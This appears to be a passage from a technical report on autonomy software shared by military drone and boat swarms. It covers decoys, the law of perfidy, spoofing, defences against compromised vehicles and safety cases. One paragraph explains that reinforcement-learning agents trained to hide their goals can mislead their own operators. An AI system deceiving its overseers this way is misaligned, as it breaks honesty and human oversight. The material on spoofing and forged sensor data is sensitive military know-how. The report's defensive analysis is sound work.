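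These figures show how many decoys Russia launches but not how well they work. Measuring that would require knowing how many interceptors Ukraine used on decoys, and daily reports rarely separate decoys from armed drones. UNN's *Russia launched one and a half hundred drones at Ukraine* (2026) reports the Ukrainian air force's preliminary count for the night of 27 November 2026, in which Ukraine stopped 110 of 155 drones and recorded hits in 27 places. The total includes an unspecified number of decoys, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 45 drones that Ukraine didn't stop were armed.

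Speed seems to have mattered more than disguise that night. In the same count, Ukraine stopped 61 per cent of the jet-powered drones but 82 per cent of the slower ones, which included the decoys. Across the wider war, Ukraine shot down a smaller share of what came in after Russia began to use jet-powered drones in large numbers in June 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), a summary of Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), *A war of drones*. This fall is therefore poor evidence that decoys had become more effective.

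Militarnyi reports that Russia fits some of the drones with reconnaissance equipment, so a drone without a warhead may still be worth shooting down. Russia has also put fake missiles on Shaheds, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. The trick relies on an earlier real threat, a Shahed that appeared in late 2025 with a working R-60 air-to-air missile. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, expected every interceptor unit to go after such an "important" target. This imitated signature is meant to draw defenders' effort away from the other drones. It doesn't save the drone carrying it, because that drone is itself dangerous.

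Ukraine also uses decoys, but the evidence for how many is weak. Soha's *Ukraine sử dụng UAV giả để lừa hệ thống phòng không Nga* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, repeats a claim by the Russian Telegram channel Rybar that up to 60 per cent of the Ukrainian drones shot down in May 2026 had no warhead. Even if that is true, decoys may have been a smaller share of the drones Ukraine launched, since they may be easier to hit.

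These accounts are evidence about deception by salvos, but none of them shows that the decoys and the armed drones exchange information in flight. They also support the arithmetic above, because Russia would be unlikely to plan to build 50,000 decoys a year if Ukraine could easily ignore them.

Public information about swarm deception at sea mostly describes what companies offer. NextGen Defense lists "electromagnetic deception" among the missions of the Sea Archer, an uncrewed Leidos boat due to run HavocAI's collaborative software. The term could cover anything from a reflector that enlarges the boat's radar echo to a transmitter that imitates another ship's radio. The article gives no test results, so this is only a claim about what the boat could carry.

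### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, permits ruses but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as ruses. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law protects them or obliges them to spare someone, while intending to betray that belief. For example, a soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire commits perfidy.

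Most decoys pass this test easily because a drone that looks armed draws enemy fire rather than signalling that it is protected from attack.

The prohibition also applies in civil wars, according to the Red Cross study of customary law summarised in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The United States accepts most of the rule, but its law of war manual suggests that such deception may be lawful if the aim is only to capture someone.

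The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) is the main guide to the law of war at sea. Legal and naval experts wrote it in a personal capacity, so it isn't a treaty, but they considered most of it to state existing law. Under the manual, a warship may fly a false flag until it launches an attack, but it may never pose as a hospital ship, a passenger ship carrying civilians or certain other protected vessels. A military aircraft may never pose as civilian or neutral.

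Software shared by boats and aircraft needs separate rules for deception in each domain, just as it needs different ways for each to hold position. If the mission layer told every vehicle in a mixed group to broadcast a civilian identity while approaching, the boats might be within the law, but the aircraft would break it at once.

The naval rules concern warships, which must have a crew under the usual legal definition. Under the Newport Manual, a more recent guide to the law of naval warfare, states may commission uncrewed warships with the right to take part in hostilities, as its drafters explained in Defense One (2023). The manual's second edition made no major changes, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

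The rule for aircraft became controversial in January 2026, when the New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had used an aircraft painted to look civilian in an attack on a boat that killed 11 people on 2 September 2025 (Zagaris, 2026, *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*). Many lawyers doubt that the law of war applied to that attack. If it did, the ban on feigning civilian status to attack unquestionably extends to aircraft, according to Just Security.

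### Four disguises for an uncrewed boat

A boat imitating a larger warship of its own side is the easiest case. The enemy sees a lawful target and may waste a missile on it, so this is a ruse, even if the boat attacks while disguised. But a boat that pretends to be a frigate beside a ferry draws fire towards the ferry, and both sides have a duty to limit harm to civilians. Before a war has begun, the enemy may also mistake the imaginary frigate for the start of an attack.

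A drone boat could probably pose legally as a small coastal fishing boat to slip past a patrol, because the *San Remo Manual* does not list fishing boats among the vessels that a warship may never imitate. The manual exempts these boats from attack as long as they are innocently employed, and in case of doubt attackers must presume that they are. The disguise is therefore most likely to fool an enemy who obeys the law. But the drone boat would have to drop it before attacking, because launching an attack while feigning civilian or exempt status is perfidy.

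It is unclear what dropping the disguise requires. Traditionally a ship hoisted its true flag, which an enemy a mile away could see. A ship fired on from beyond the horizon can detect the attacking boat only by radar and by the boat's radio signals, such as the identity that civilian ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Some lawyers think the boat must at least stop sending false signals, and possibly announce its true identity. The exception for false flags in Additional Protocol I doesn't mention electronic signals, so it may not cover a false AIS identity even before an attack.

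Suppose one boat in a swarm poses as a fishing boat and sends the position of an enemy ship to six armed boats, which show their true identity and attack. The disguised boat has not fired, but if the group counts as the weapon, as in the earlier case of the scout and the bomb, part of the weapon was feigning civilian status when the attack began. The manual doesn't settle this. A cautious commander would order every boat to drop its disguise before any of them attacks.

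When drones pose as fishing boats, much of the harm falls on fishermen. *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia* argues that China's use of fishing vessels to support its navy may make it virtually impossible to tell ordinary fishing vessels from those working for the navy. Disguised drones would have the same effect, because every successful attack would give the enemy a reason to stop sparing boats that look like them.

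Feigning distress is the clearest violation. The *San Remo Manual* lists an attack under cover of a distress signal as an example of perfidy. If a boat sends a false distress call only to lure a patrol ship away, without an attack, Article 37 may not apply because nobody is killed, injured or captured. But maritime safety rules forbid misusing distress signals, and ships might ignore the next real call. Perfidy also requires intent. A boat that idles because its link has failed and attacks when the link returns has not feigned distress, although an enemy who watched it drift may think it did.

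In the last case, a boat or drone copies the coded reply by which enemy vehicles recognise each other. This is normally a lawful ruse, because the enemy trusts the vehicle as one of their own, not as something the law protects. The 2009 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare includes false military codes among such ruses. However, Additional Protocol I forbids using enemy flags, emblems and uniforms during an attack, and lawyers could argue about whether an electronic code counts as an emblem. A military aircraft may never copy an airliner's code, because airliners are civilian.

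### Keeping one's own side correctly informed

Suppose six boats cross a strait at night and one of them imitates a frigate. The enemy should see a frigate, but the operator has to see a small boat imitating one. The other five boats need its real position to keep clear of it, and an allied aircraft needs enough information not to attack it or rely on it for protection.

The false signal could easily return as evidence. If another boat picks up the imitation and reports a sighting, the group may agree on a frigate that doesn't exist and send a boat to investigate. The consensus methods described earlier would spread the mistake, because the vehicles exchange values without a record of where each one came from. (False data that an enemy feeds into the group is the subject of the next section.)

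Misleading routes can confuse operators too. If a boat with orders for East Harbour sails to West Harbour first, it looks faulty, and an operator who doesn't know about the detour may abort the mission. The operator's display should therefore show the real destination and mark the detour as deliberate.

One way to prevent these errors is to keep a single true record of each vehicle's position, identity, destination and weapons. The software that creates the deception could read this record but not change it. The system would send false messages only through transmitters aimed at outsiders and would label them as false in its own logs. The same principle applies to read-backs of spoken orders.

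Separating what the operator is told from what the adversary sees is more important when behaviour is learned. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* builds deceptive agents by inverting goal recognition, so that they prefer actions that make their real goal look less likely. If the operator can judge the vehicle's intentions only from its movements, the same training misleads the operator too. The operator therefore has to receive the true goal through a channel that the trained policy can't influence.

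Whether to tell allies about a decoy is a choice between secrecy and safety. The more people who know that the apparent frigate is a decoy boat, the more likely the enemy is to find out. But an ally who doesn't know may send a real ship to join it or, if it imitates an enemy vessel, sink it. A compromise would be to mark the contact as "do not attack, do not rely on" without giving the reason. Civilian ships can't receive even this marking. If the boat broadcasts a false position two miles from its real one, a tanker may steer round the false position and towards the boat, whose collision avoidance must then keep it clear without the tanker's help.

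The legality of a disguise depends on intent and timing, so logs should record who authorised it, what the boat transmitted, where it really was and when the disguise ended. If a boat posing as a fishing vessel stopped its false broadcast at 10:21 and fired at 10:22, investigators could use the log to clear the commander of perfidy. If the log stored only the transmitted data, they would have the same false information the boat broadcast.

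The audit rule in Directive 3000.09 and the orchestrator challenge's guidance on displays partly cover how software that deceives outsiders must report to its own side. A display that gave operators a false position would be hard to reconcile with either. But these are general requirements, and it is unclear whether any programme has published a rule specific to such software. NextGen Defense describes a single interface for HavocAI's mixed groups without explaining how it would distinguish real contacts from false ones.

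A buyer could test for the problem during an exercise. Each boat would carry a sealed position recorder with no connection to its other software, and the group would run a mission with its deception switched on. Afterwards, evaluators would compare the recorded positions with those the operators and allies had seen on their screens. Any difference beyond normal navigation error would be a fault, however well the boats had fooled the other side.

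## How a swarm copes with false data and compromised vehicles

Enemies can feed false information to a swarm, and some of the false information in a swarm has no enemy behind it. Suppose that five boats are tracking a ship together. One of them may work from the wrong speed for four different reasons:

| Case | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | A report arrives ten minutes late or never | Time stamps and expiry times |
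| Wrong sensor data | Salt on a lens spoils a camera's range estimate | Comparison with other sensors |
| Spoofed signals | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites | Signed signals, and instruments that don't use satellites |
| Compromised vehicle | A captured boat sends false reports under its own name | Comparison with other vehicles' reports over time |

Lost data is the easiest case to handle, because software can ignore any report that is too old. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues delayed a camera's confirmation of an intruder in 20 simulated runs, and the software didn't start a mission in any of them.

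Wrong sensor data comes from a vehicle that correctly passes on a bad measurement. *SwarnRaft* (2025) gives the example of satellite signals that bounce off buildings and distort drones' height estimates. Such errors are hard to tell from attacks. According to *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025), blocked views and worn sensors can look like an attack or hide one, so security models from ordinary computer networks suit drones poorly.

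Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Authentication shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it, usually with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Together they keep outsiders from posing as members of the swarm, but they don't protect it from a member that the enemy controls. If an enemy captures a boat or takes over its software, the boat still has its key and can put a valid signature on a false speed report.

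Signatures protect the content of messages that a compromised vehicle only relays. If the operator signs every order, a captured boat can hold back an order to stop, but it can't forge one. If the boat alters a message it relays, the receiver can detect the change but may not be able to identify which relay made it. Farina (2026) tested a method called DRUID, which repositions drones to help find the one responsible, on 178,731 modelled drone networks. DRUID identified the drone responsible in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for an earlier method.

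### False positions from satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones use a public format. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing gives it a wrong one that looks normal.

In a swarm, one vehicle's false position can also mislead the others. A spoofed boat reports the wrong position to its neighbours, so they keep clear of the wrong patch of water, and it bids for tasks using wrong distances. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the resilience of UAV networks against GPS spoofing attacks*, warn that spoofing can harm both single drones' obstacle avoidance and the network as a whole, and propose that the drones detect it together. Abima, Bashir and colleagues, in *A survey on GNSS spoofing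 attacks on UAV swarms*, found that researchers have concentrated on single drones and examined the weaknesses of cooperating groups much less.

A receiver can check the signals themselves for spoofing. Military signals are encrypted, and Europe's Galileo system signs some of its civilian navigation data. Real signals come from many parts of the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can also detect a single false transmitter because all its signals come from one direction.

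A boat can also compare its satellite position with its other instruments. At a steady 12 knots it covers two nautical miles in ten minutes, so if the receiver shows three, something is wrong. But the error in a position estimated from speed and compass readings grows with distance. If it is 2 per cent of the distance travelled, it reaches about 75 metres after two miles, and the check will miss any false shift smaller than that.

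Vehicles can also check their positions against their neighbours'. If the travel time of a radio signal puts boats A and B 1,000 metres apart but their satellite positions are 1,600 metres apart, at least one position is wrong. If A also disagrees with C, while B and C agree with each other, A's position is probably the wrong one. This check can fail. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) showed that spoofed receivers can keep nearly the right distance from each other. A group whose reported positions had all shifted a mile east would pass, so the group needs at least one reference that doesn't come from satellites, such as a radar bearing on a headland.

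### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

Suppose the five boats report the ship's speed as 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100 knots, and the last boat is compromised. The plain average is 28.6 knots. If the boats drop the highest and lowest reports and average the other three, they get 11 knots, which is close to the 10.75 average of the four sound boats.

Whatever number the compromised boat sends, even a plausible one, the result stays between 10.3 and 11, because the rule drops that number unless it lies between true ones.

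The rule fails if two boats are compromised. If the boat that reported 12 also sends 100, dropping one report at each end leaves 10, 11 and 100, which average 40.3. Dropping two at each end leaves only the middle report, 11, but if three of the five boats send 100, the middle report is false.

The averaging method described earlier has no such protection, because a single vehicle that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to that value. If the five boats all hear each other and take the plain average every round, while the compromised boat keeps sending 100, the other four reach 28.6 knots after one round and about 90 after ten.

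LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a version that drops extreme values in every round. Designers first choose F, the number of compromised vehicles that the group should withstand. Each vehicle then repeats three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
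3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F set to 1, the four sound boats now reach almost the same figure in two rounds and settle on about 10.9:

| Round | Boats A and B | Boat C | Boat D | Compromised boat E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 11 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.75 | 11 | 11 | 100 |
| 2 | 10.88 | 10.92 | 10.92 | 100 |

### How many bad members, and how many links

If every vehicle hears every other and a compromised one has to send the same value to all of them, the method works as long as fewer than half the vehicles are compromised, which means up to two out of five or 14 out of 30. If compromised vehicles can send different values to different neighbours, they must make up less than a third of the swarm, so the limits fall to one out of five and nine out of 30. Radio broadcasts usually fit the first assumption, while separate links to each neighbour fit the second.

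With fewer links, it matters which boats are linked. Suppose eight boats form two groups of four. Each boat hears everyone in its own group and two boats in the other. An enemy would have to remove five boats to split this network, so it is well connected by the usual measure. Now suppose F is 2, and one group starts at 10 knots and the other at 20. Every boat discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no boat is compromised.

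LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, which they call robustness. For F compromised vehicles that send everyone the same value, their method is certain to work only if the network passes this test: for any two groups of vehicles with no member in common, either every vehicle in one of the groups hears directly from at least F + 1 vehicles outside its own group, or at least F + 1 vehicles in the two groups combined do. The eight boats pass this test for F = 1 but fail it for F = 2, because none of them hears from three boats outside its own group.

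Checking an existing network is slow because it involves comparing pairs of groups of vehicles, and 30 boats can form about 100 trillion such pairs. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method. Building a network that is sure to pass is easier. Designers can start with a small group in which every vehicle hears all the others, then let each new vehicle hear at least 2F + 1 of those already there.

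For 30 boats and F = 2, this takes 135 two-way links, compared with 29 for a simple line and 435 if every boat communicates with every other. At one message per link in each direction, the boats would exchange 270 messages a round, compared with 58 for the line. Broadcasting to several neighbours at once can cut the number of transmissions, but the boats must then stay closer together or transmit with more power, which makes them easier to find.

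LeBlanc and colleagues tested the new method only in simulation, using 14 vehicles and compromising the one with the most links. Under ordinary averaging, that vehicle prevented agreement and drove the others outside their original range of values. Under the new method, the others agreed. The network doesn't have to pass the test all the time, since removing about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds slowed agreement but didn't prevent it.

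The guarantee is also only that the group will end up somewhere within the range of the sound vehicles' starting values. In the simulated network, the compromised vehicle could have chosen any value in that range. This hardly matters if the boats' speed estimates differ by two knots, but if their estimates of a submarine's position are spread over five miles, the compromised vehicle could determine which part of those five miles the group searches first.

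### True reports that look false

Suppose four boats still estimate the ship's speed at about 11 knots, while the fifth, which is nearest to the ship, measures 25 because the ship has just sped up. The other four discard the only correct report, just as they would discard a false report of 100. The fifth boat does not discard its own value, but it moves its estimate towards theirs.

Discarding extreme readings works best when all the vehicles measure the same thing about equally well. It works poorly in a search, because the most valuable report may be one that no other vehicle can confirm yet. A better response to a lone sighting is to send a second boat to look. That uses fuel, and a compromised boat could waste a lot of it with repeated false alarms.

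The method doesn't protect auctions either. Boats that divide tasks by auction relay the highest bid, so a compromised boat could outbid the others for every sector and then search none of them. To guard against this, the other boats could reject bids that are impossible given the bidder's position and speed, and reopen a task if nobody makes progress on it.

### Admitting allied vehicles

Any rule that counts reports depends on an accurate count of the vehicles. If one enemy transmitter could pose as ten boats, it would outvote five real ones. A swarm therefore needs a way to admit vehicles, including allied ones it has never encountered.

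*Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, by the Finnish researchers Lassfolk and Kari, describes an identification scheme that starts at the depot. There, an organisation that the coalition trusts gives each drone a certificate, a signed statement of the drone's identity and properties. The drone also stores the public keys of all the organisations whose certificates it should accept. It then adds its certificate, a time stamp, a sequence number and a signature to every message it sends.

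A receiver starts with the checks that take the least computation, which are whether it trusts the certificate's issuer and whether the message is recent. Only then does it verify the certificate and the signature. It can do all this without contacting headquarters or transmitting anything, so a valuable drone can listen to two cheap ones exchanging messages and confirm that one of them is an ally before it reveals itself by using that drone as a relay. A fixed station could also broadcast its signed position to help drones that have lost satellite navigation.

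Lassfolk and Kari cite earlier work in which the extra data adds 13 to 27 per cent to messages of 500 to 1,000 bytes, or roughly 130 bytes at both ends of that range. If the amount is fixed, a 50-byte position report would grow to more than three times its size, which matters in a swarm that already overloads its network.

Lassfolk and Kari describe the scheme in words and pseudocode, and report no simulations or field tests. They also leave open what to do about captured drones. Short-lived certificates would limit the damage, but a drone may sit in a depot for months before use, and getting a new certificate to it after that can be hard. Even with a 24-hour certificate, if an enemy captures a drone after two hours, the other drones will still accept it as friendly for another 22.

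The alternative is a list of drones to reject. Someone needs the authority to add drones to it, and the list has to reach vehicles that may be out of contact. In a coalition, that authority is also a political problem, since one country may not want another to be able to expel its drones during a battle. If the drones decided instead, a compromised one could report sound ones as compromised.

### Scores that rise and fall

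Dynamic trust scores are meant to catch vehicles that start sending false reports after they have been admitted to the swarm. In a simple version, each boat keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour. A report that fits the other evidence moves the score a fifth of the way towards 1, and one that doesn't moves it a fifth of the way towards 0. A boat that starts at 1 and sends four bad reports in a row falls to 0.41, and the others could ignore any boat that scores below 0.5. But a boat that reports correctly for a week and then sends one false report at the start of an attack still scores 0.8, well above that threshold.

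Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, combine such scores with a measure called vacuity, which shows how little evidence a recogniser has for its answer. The usual formula is

vacuity = K / (E + K)

where K is the number of possible labels and E is the total evidence for all of them. With two labels, "fishing boat" and "warship", vacuity is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.2 if E is 8. SHIELD uses vacuity to adjust trust between drones, to detect intrusions and to determine when to ask the operator a yes-or-no question. It also quarantines drones whose behaviour is inconsistent.

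SHIELD was tested in simulations of 8 to 32 drones on a surveillance mission under six kinds of attack: satellite-navigation spoofing, jamming, false reports from members, replayed old messages, malicious software and network intrusion. Compared with other methods, it improved mission success by up to 60 per cent in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, and needed 53 per cent fewer human interventions. It detected over 80 per cent of compromised drones, with under 15 per cent false positives.

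Those detection rates are less reassuring when few drones are compromised. Suppose that two of 32 drones are compromised and that both rates apply to each drone over a mission. At the limits that Wasif and colleagues give, SHIELD would catch 1.6 compromised drones on average and wrongly flag 4.5 sound ones. Most of the quarantined drones would then be sound, and the swarm would lose their sensors and radio links, which it needs to resist any compromised drones that SHIELD missed.

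Other defences are at a similar stage. *TRIBES* (2026) keeps trust records on a blockchain, and its simulations included attacks in which one intruder pretends to be many vehicles. Rudzītis and Chiumento, of the University of Twente, add a filter to drones that already have trained policies. Each drone learns what messages to expect in normal operation and gives less weight to those that don't fit. The filter doesn't need examples of attacks, but it may also give too little weight to a true report of something new.

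A drone can also check itself for signs of attack. FIU News' *SHIELD activated* describes an unrelated system, also called SHIELD, which took 0.21 seconds on average to detect an attack on a single drone and 0.36 seconds to recover. Those tests used real hardware connected to a simulation in a laboratory. There appears to be no public field test of any of these trust systems on a swarm under attack.

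### When the majority is wrong

All these methods assume that most vehicles are right, or at least that they make different mistakes. Suppose five boats each have a recogniser that mislabels one ship in ten. If their errors are independent, at least three are wrong about the same ship less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five run the same model and it mislabels the same ships from every angle, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real boats see the ship from different positions, so the true figure is probably between these two.

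Voting can do harm when most vehicles share the same recogniser. Suppose an enemy decoy boat imitates a frigate, and four boats with the same recogniser report a frigate. A fifth boat, which uses another company's software and an infrared camera, correctly reports a small boat. A majority vote rejects its report. If trust scores are based on agreement, the fifth boat's score falls each time it repeats the report, until the group quarantines the only boat that was right. Vacuity may not reveal the error either, because a recogniser fooled by a good decoy can have plenty of evidence for the wrong label.

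No published test appears to cover a swarm in which every member runs the same recogniser and sees the same misleading scene. The closest evidence is from the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, in which the software requires different types of sensor to agree. When a radio sensor contradicted the radar by labelling a contact as civilian, the software started no mission in any of 20 runs. But when the researchers supplied forged radar, radio and camera observations that agreed with each other, the software confirmed a nonexistent threat in all 20 runs.

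A mission went ahead in all ten runs where a supervisor authorised it and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused. The supervisor was a script, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would notice the forgery. A person who saw only that three types of sensor agreed would have little reason to refuse.

Designers can reduce the problem by counting independent sources instead of vehicles. Four boats with the same recogniser would share one vote on what a picture shows, while their four separate radar ranges could still count as four. Each report would have to include the sensor and software version that produced it. Buying recognisers from different companies also helps, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share errors. The operator's display should also distinguish sources from vehicles. "Four of five boats confirm a frigate"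 is misleading if one model produced all four labels, and the operator would learn more from the infrared picture that the majority rejected.

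## What a safety case for shared autonomy software must show

Buyers in British defence usually rely on a safety case to decide whether software shared by boats and aircraft is safe enough to use near people. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case for a patrol boat in a sheltered strait therefore doesn't cover the same boat in the open Atlantic, or a drone that runs the same code.

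A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this boat will stop before it hits a swimmer in daylight". The evidence might be 200 trials in which the boat stopped in front of a dummy. The argument explains why those trials support the claim, for example that the dummy looks like a swimmer to the boat's camera. If the dummy wore an orange vest in every trial, the argument fails for swimmers in dark clothing, even though all 200 results are genuine.

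The British standard treats safety narrowly, as a matter of risk to life, which includes injury and damage to health. It covers reliability and military effectiveness only where they affect that risk. A boat that often fails to start is unreliable but safe at its mooring, while a drone can reliably complete its route and still be unsafe because it crosses the path of an airliner. Security against attackers becomes a safety matter when a break-in could cause an accident. Because weapons are meant to do harm, their safety case is mainly about unintended harm. If a recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the error makes the weapon less effective and also endangers civilians.

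### What the standards ask for

Under the British standard, the contractor produces the safety case and must use diverse evidence, so that an error in one test doesn't undermine the whole argument. The contractor must also use methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. Risks must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The contractor can stop reducing a tolerable risk only once an accountable official has judged that the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

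The rules on interfaces are the most useful for shared software. Each contractor has to record what it assumes about other systems and what their makers may assume about its own. Suppose the mission software relies on position reports less than one second old, but the boat's maker promises only that they will be less than three seconds old. The two companies should find the mismatch in these records before the boat goes to sea. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that this will not catch every unsafe combination.

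The American standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended text of 27 September 2023 as the current edition, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in safety rules dated 1 May 2026. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. The slides mention a possible successor, 882F, but nobody appears to have published it.

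Engineers who follow 882E rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the combination determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. They also rate how much control the software has. Software that could kill someone before anyone can intervene needs the most thorough analysis and testing. The standard doesn't require an overall argument that the system is safe. A contract can order a safety assessment report, or a hazard analysis of several systems working together. But if the contract names no tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. A careless buyer could therefore receive one hazard analysis for the boat, another for the drone and very little about the two together.

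Trained neural networks need extra work under either standard. The British one allows for cases where engineers cannot trace a safety requirement to a particular part of a network, and calls for an alternative argument. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such an argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single trained component, such as a ship recogniser. Engineers define what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, justify the training data, test the model on separate data, and check that it still works once installed. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the complete system. Engineers start with the place where the system will operate and the dangerous situations that could arise there, then show how the system will stay safe, including when it leaves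 its operating envelope.

| Method | What the engineers produce | What a swarm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Def Stan 00-056 (UK) | An argument that the system is safe in a stated use | A choice of methods for analysing the group |
| MIL-STD-882E (US) | A record of hazards, their ratings and who accepted them | An argument that connects the hazards of different vehicles |
| AMLAS | An argument for one trained component | Everything outside that component |
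| SACE | An argument for an autonomous system in its surroundings | Extra work on vehicles from different makers |

Outsiders rarely see a military safety case. Even the UK Ministry of Defence may not receive the full case from its contractor unless the contract requires it. The public announcements about the A-GRA flights and the orchestrator challenge describe demonstrations and tests but don't set out a safety case, though the programmes may have unpublished ones.

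### A skeleton case for a boat and a drone

Suppose a navy wants one autonomy stack for a patrol boat and a fixed-wing drone that search a strait together. The top claim might be that, in this strait, by day, with waves up to two metres, the pair pose a tolerable risk to people at sea, in the air and on shore. That claim rests on five premises:

1. Each vehicle is safe by itself.
2. The shared mission layer respects each vehicle's limits.
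3. Operating as a group adds no unacceptable hazard.
4. The operator can intervene in time.
5. Updates keep the other four premises true.

The evidence that each vehicle is safe alone would come from sea and flight trials, analysis of engine and steering failures, and tests of collision avoidance. The main weakness of this evidence is that the trials reflect how each maker expected its vehicle to be used. A boat on harbour patrol might spend ten minutes a day in a ferry lane. As a radio relay for the drone, it might have to wait there for five hours, which would multiply its exposure to ferries by 30 without any change to the boat.

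To show that the mission layer respects each vehicle's limits, the makers could list those limits in a form the software can read, such as minimum speed, turning radius and fuel reserve. Testers would then send impossible orders and check that the vehicle layer refuses them. But a limit can depend on what the vehicle is doing. In a level turn, an aircraft's stall speed rises to

stall speed in the turn = stall speed in straight flight / √(cos φ)

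where φ is the bank angle. If the drone stalls at 40 metres per second in straight flight, it stalls at about 57 in a turn with a bank of 60 degrees. Mission software that knows only the figure of 40 could order that turn at 50 metres per second. A good vehicle layer would refuse, and the drone would then not be where the boat expects it.

The evidence about the group would come from a joint hazard analysis, simulations with delays and lost vehicles, and exercises with both vehicles running. It is difficult to cover every case. If the navy later expands the group to ten vehicles, and each can be working normally, late, silent or wrong, there are over a million combinations before anyone considers weather or position. Engineers can treat many of these as equivalent, but they have to justify doing so. Even a small change can be harmful, as it was in the formation that became unstable when its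 vehicles gained a correct extra link.

The navy would have to measure how long operators take to notice a problem and correct it. Suppose the drone is flying at 60 metres per second towards a hovering helicopter 1.5 kilometres away. At a bank of 30 degrees, it has to start turning about 540 metres short of the helicopter to pass 200 metres clear of it, so the operator has 16 seconds. An operator who takes six seconds to notice the problem, five to understand it, three to give the order and one to get it through the link has one second to spare. If the operator first spends ten seconds on the boat, the order arrives too late. A good fan-out figure wouldn't prevent this. Operators are also least able to intervene when the link has failed, which may be when the group most needs them to.

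The premise about updates needs records of which software each vehicle runs, an analysis of what each change could affect, and repeated tests. Even with this evidence, an update can pass every old test and still break an assumption that nobody thought to test.

### How many hours of testing are enough

Testing can support these premises only up to a point. If a system fails at random at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For 95 per cent confidence, engineers find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

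e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / t

After 3,000 failure-free hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is one failure per 1,000 hours. The true rate may well be much lower, or even zero. But if it were higher, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would have finished without a failure.

| Rate that the test supports | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
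| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years |

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The navy would then need about 1,740 more failure-free hours to support the original claim of one failure per 1,000 hours. If engineers repair the fault instead, they have changed the software, and strictly the count starts again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates expected of the most critical flight software.

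It is easy to overcount a swarm's operating hours as safety evidence. Thirty boats running together for 100 hours produce 3,000 boat-hours, which may be enough to support a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours for a single boat. But the group has run for only 100 hours, which can't support a rate better than about one per 33 hours for the whole group failing together. The beta factor measures faults of this kind, which matter most for shared software.

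Simulation is faster. A thousand computers, each running at ten times real speed, could simulate three million hours in less than two weeks. But the tests would expose only failures that the simulator can reproduce. For example, if the simulator doesn't model fishing nets, no simulated boat will catch its propeller in one.

### When boat hours count for a drone

A safety case for a drone can reasonably count hours the software has run on boats only for parts of the software that are identical on both vehicles, receive the same range of inputs and can fail in the same ways. Suppose a company has run its software for 2,900 hours on boats and 100 on drones. It may be able to claim all 3,000 hours for the code that checks digital signatures on messages. For the code that plans turns, it can claim only the 100 drone hours, because a boat can stop halfway through a turn and a fixed-wing aircraft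 can't.

A safe record on one vehicle may not show that identical code is safe on another. Suppose the stack stores each vehicle's distance from its launch point in metres as a signed 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767. A patrol boat that never goes more than 30 kilometres from port could run for decades without a problem. A drone flying straight out at 60 metres per second would exceed the limit after about nine minutes, and nobody could have predicted this from the boat's record. A second computer running the same code would fail at the same distance.

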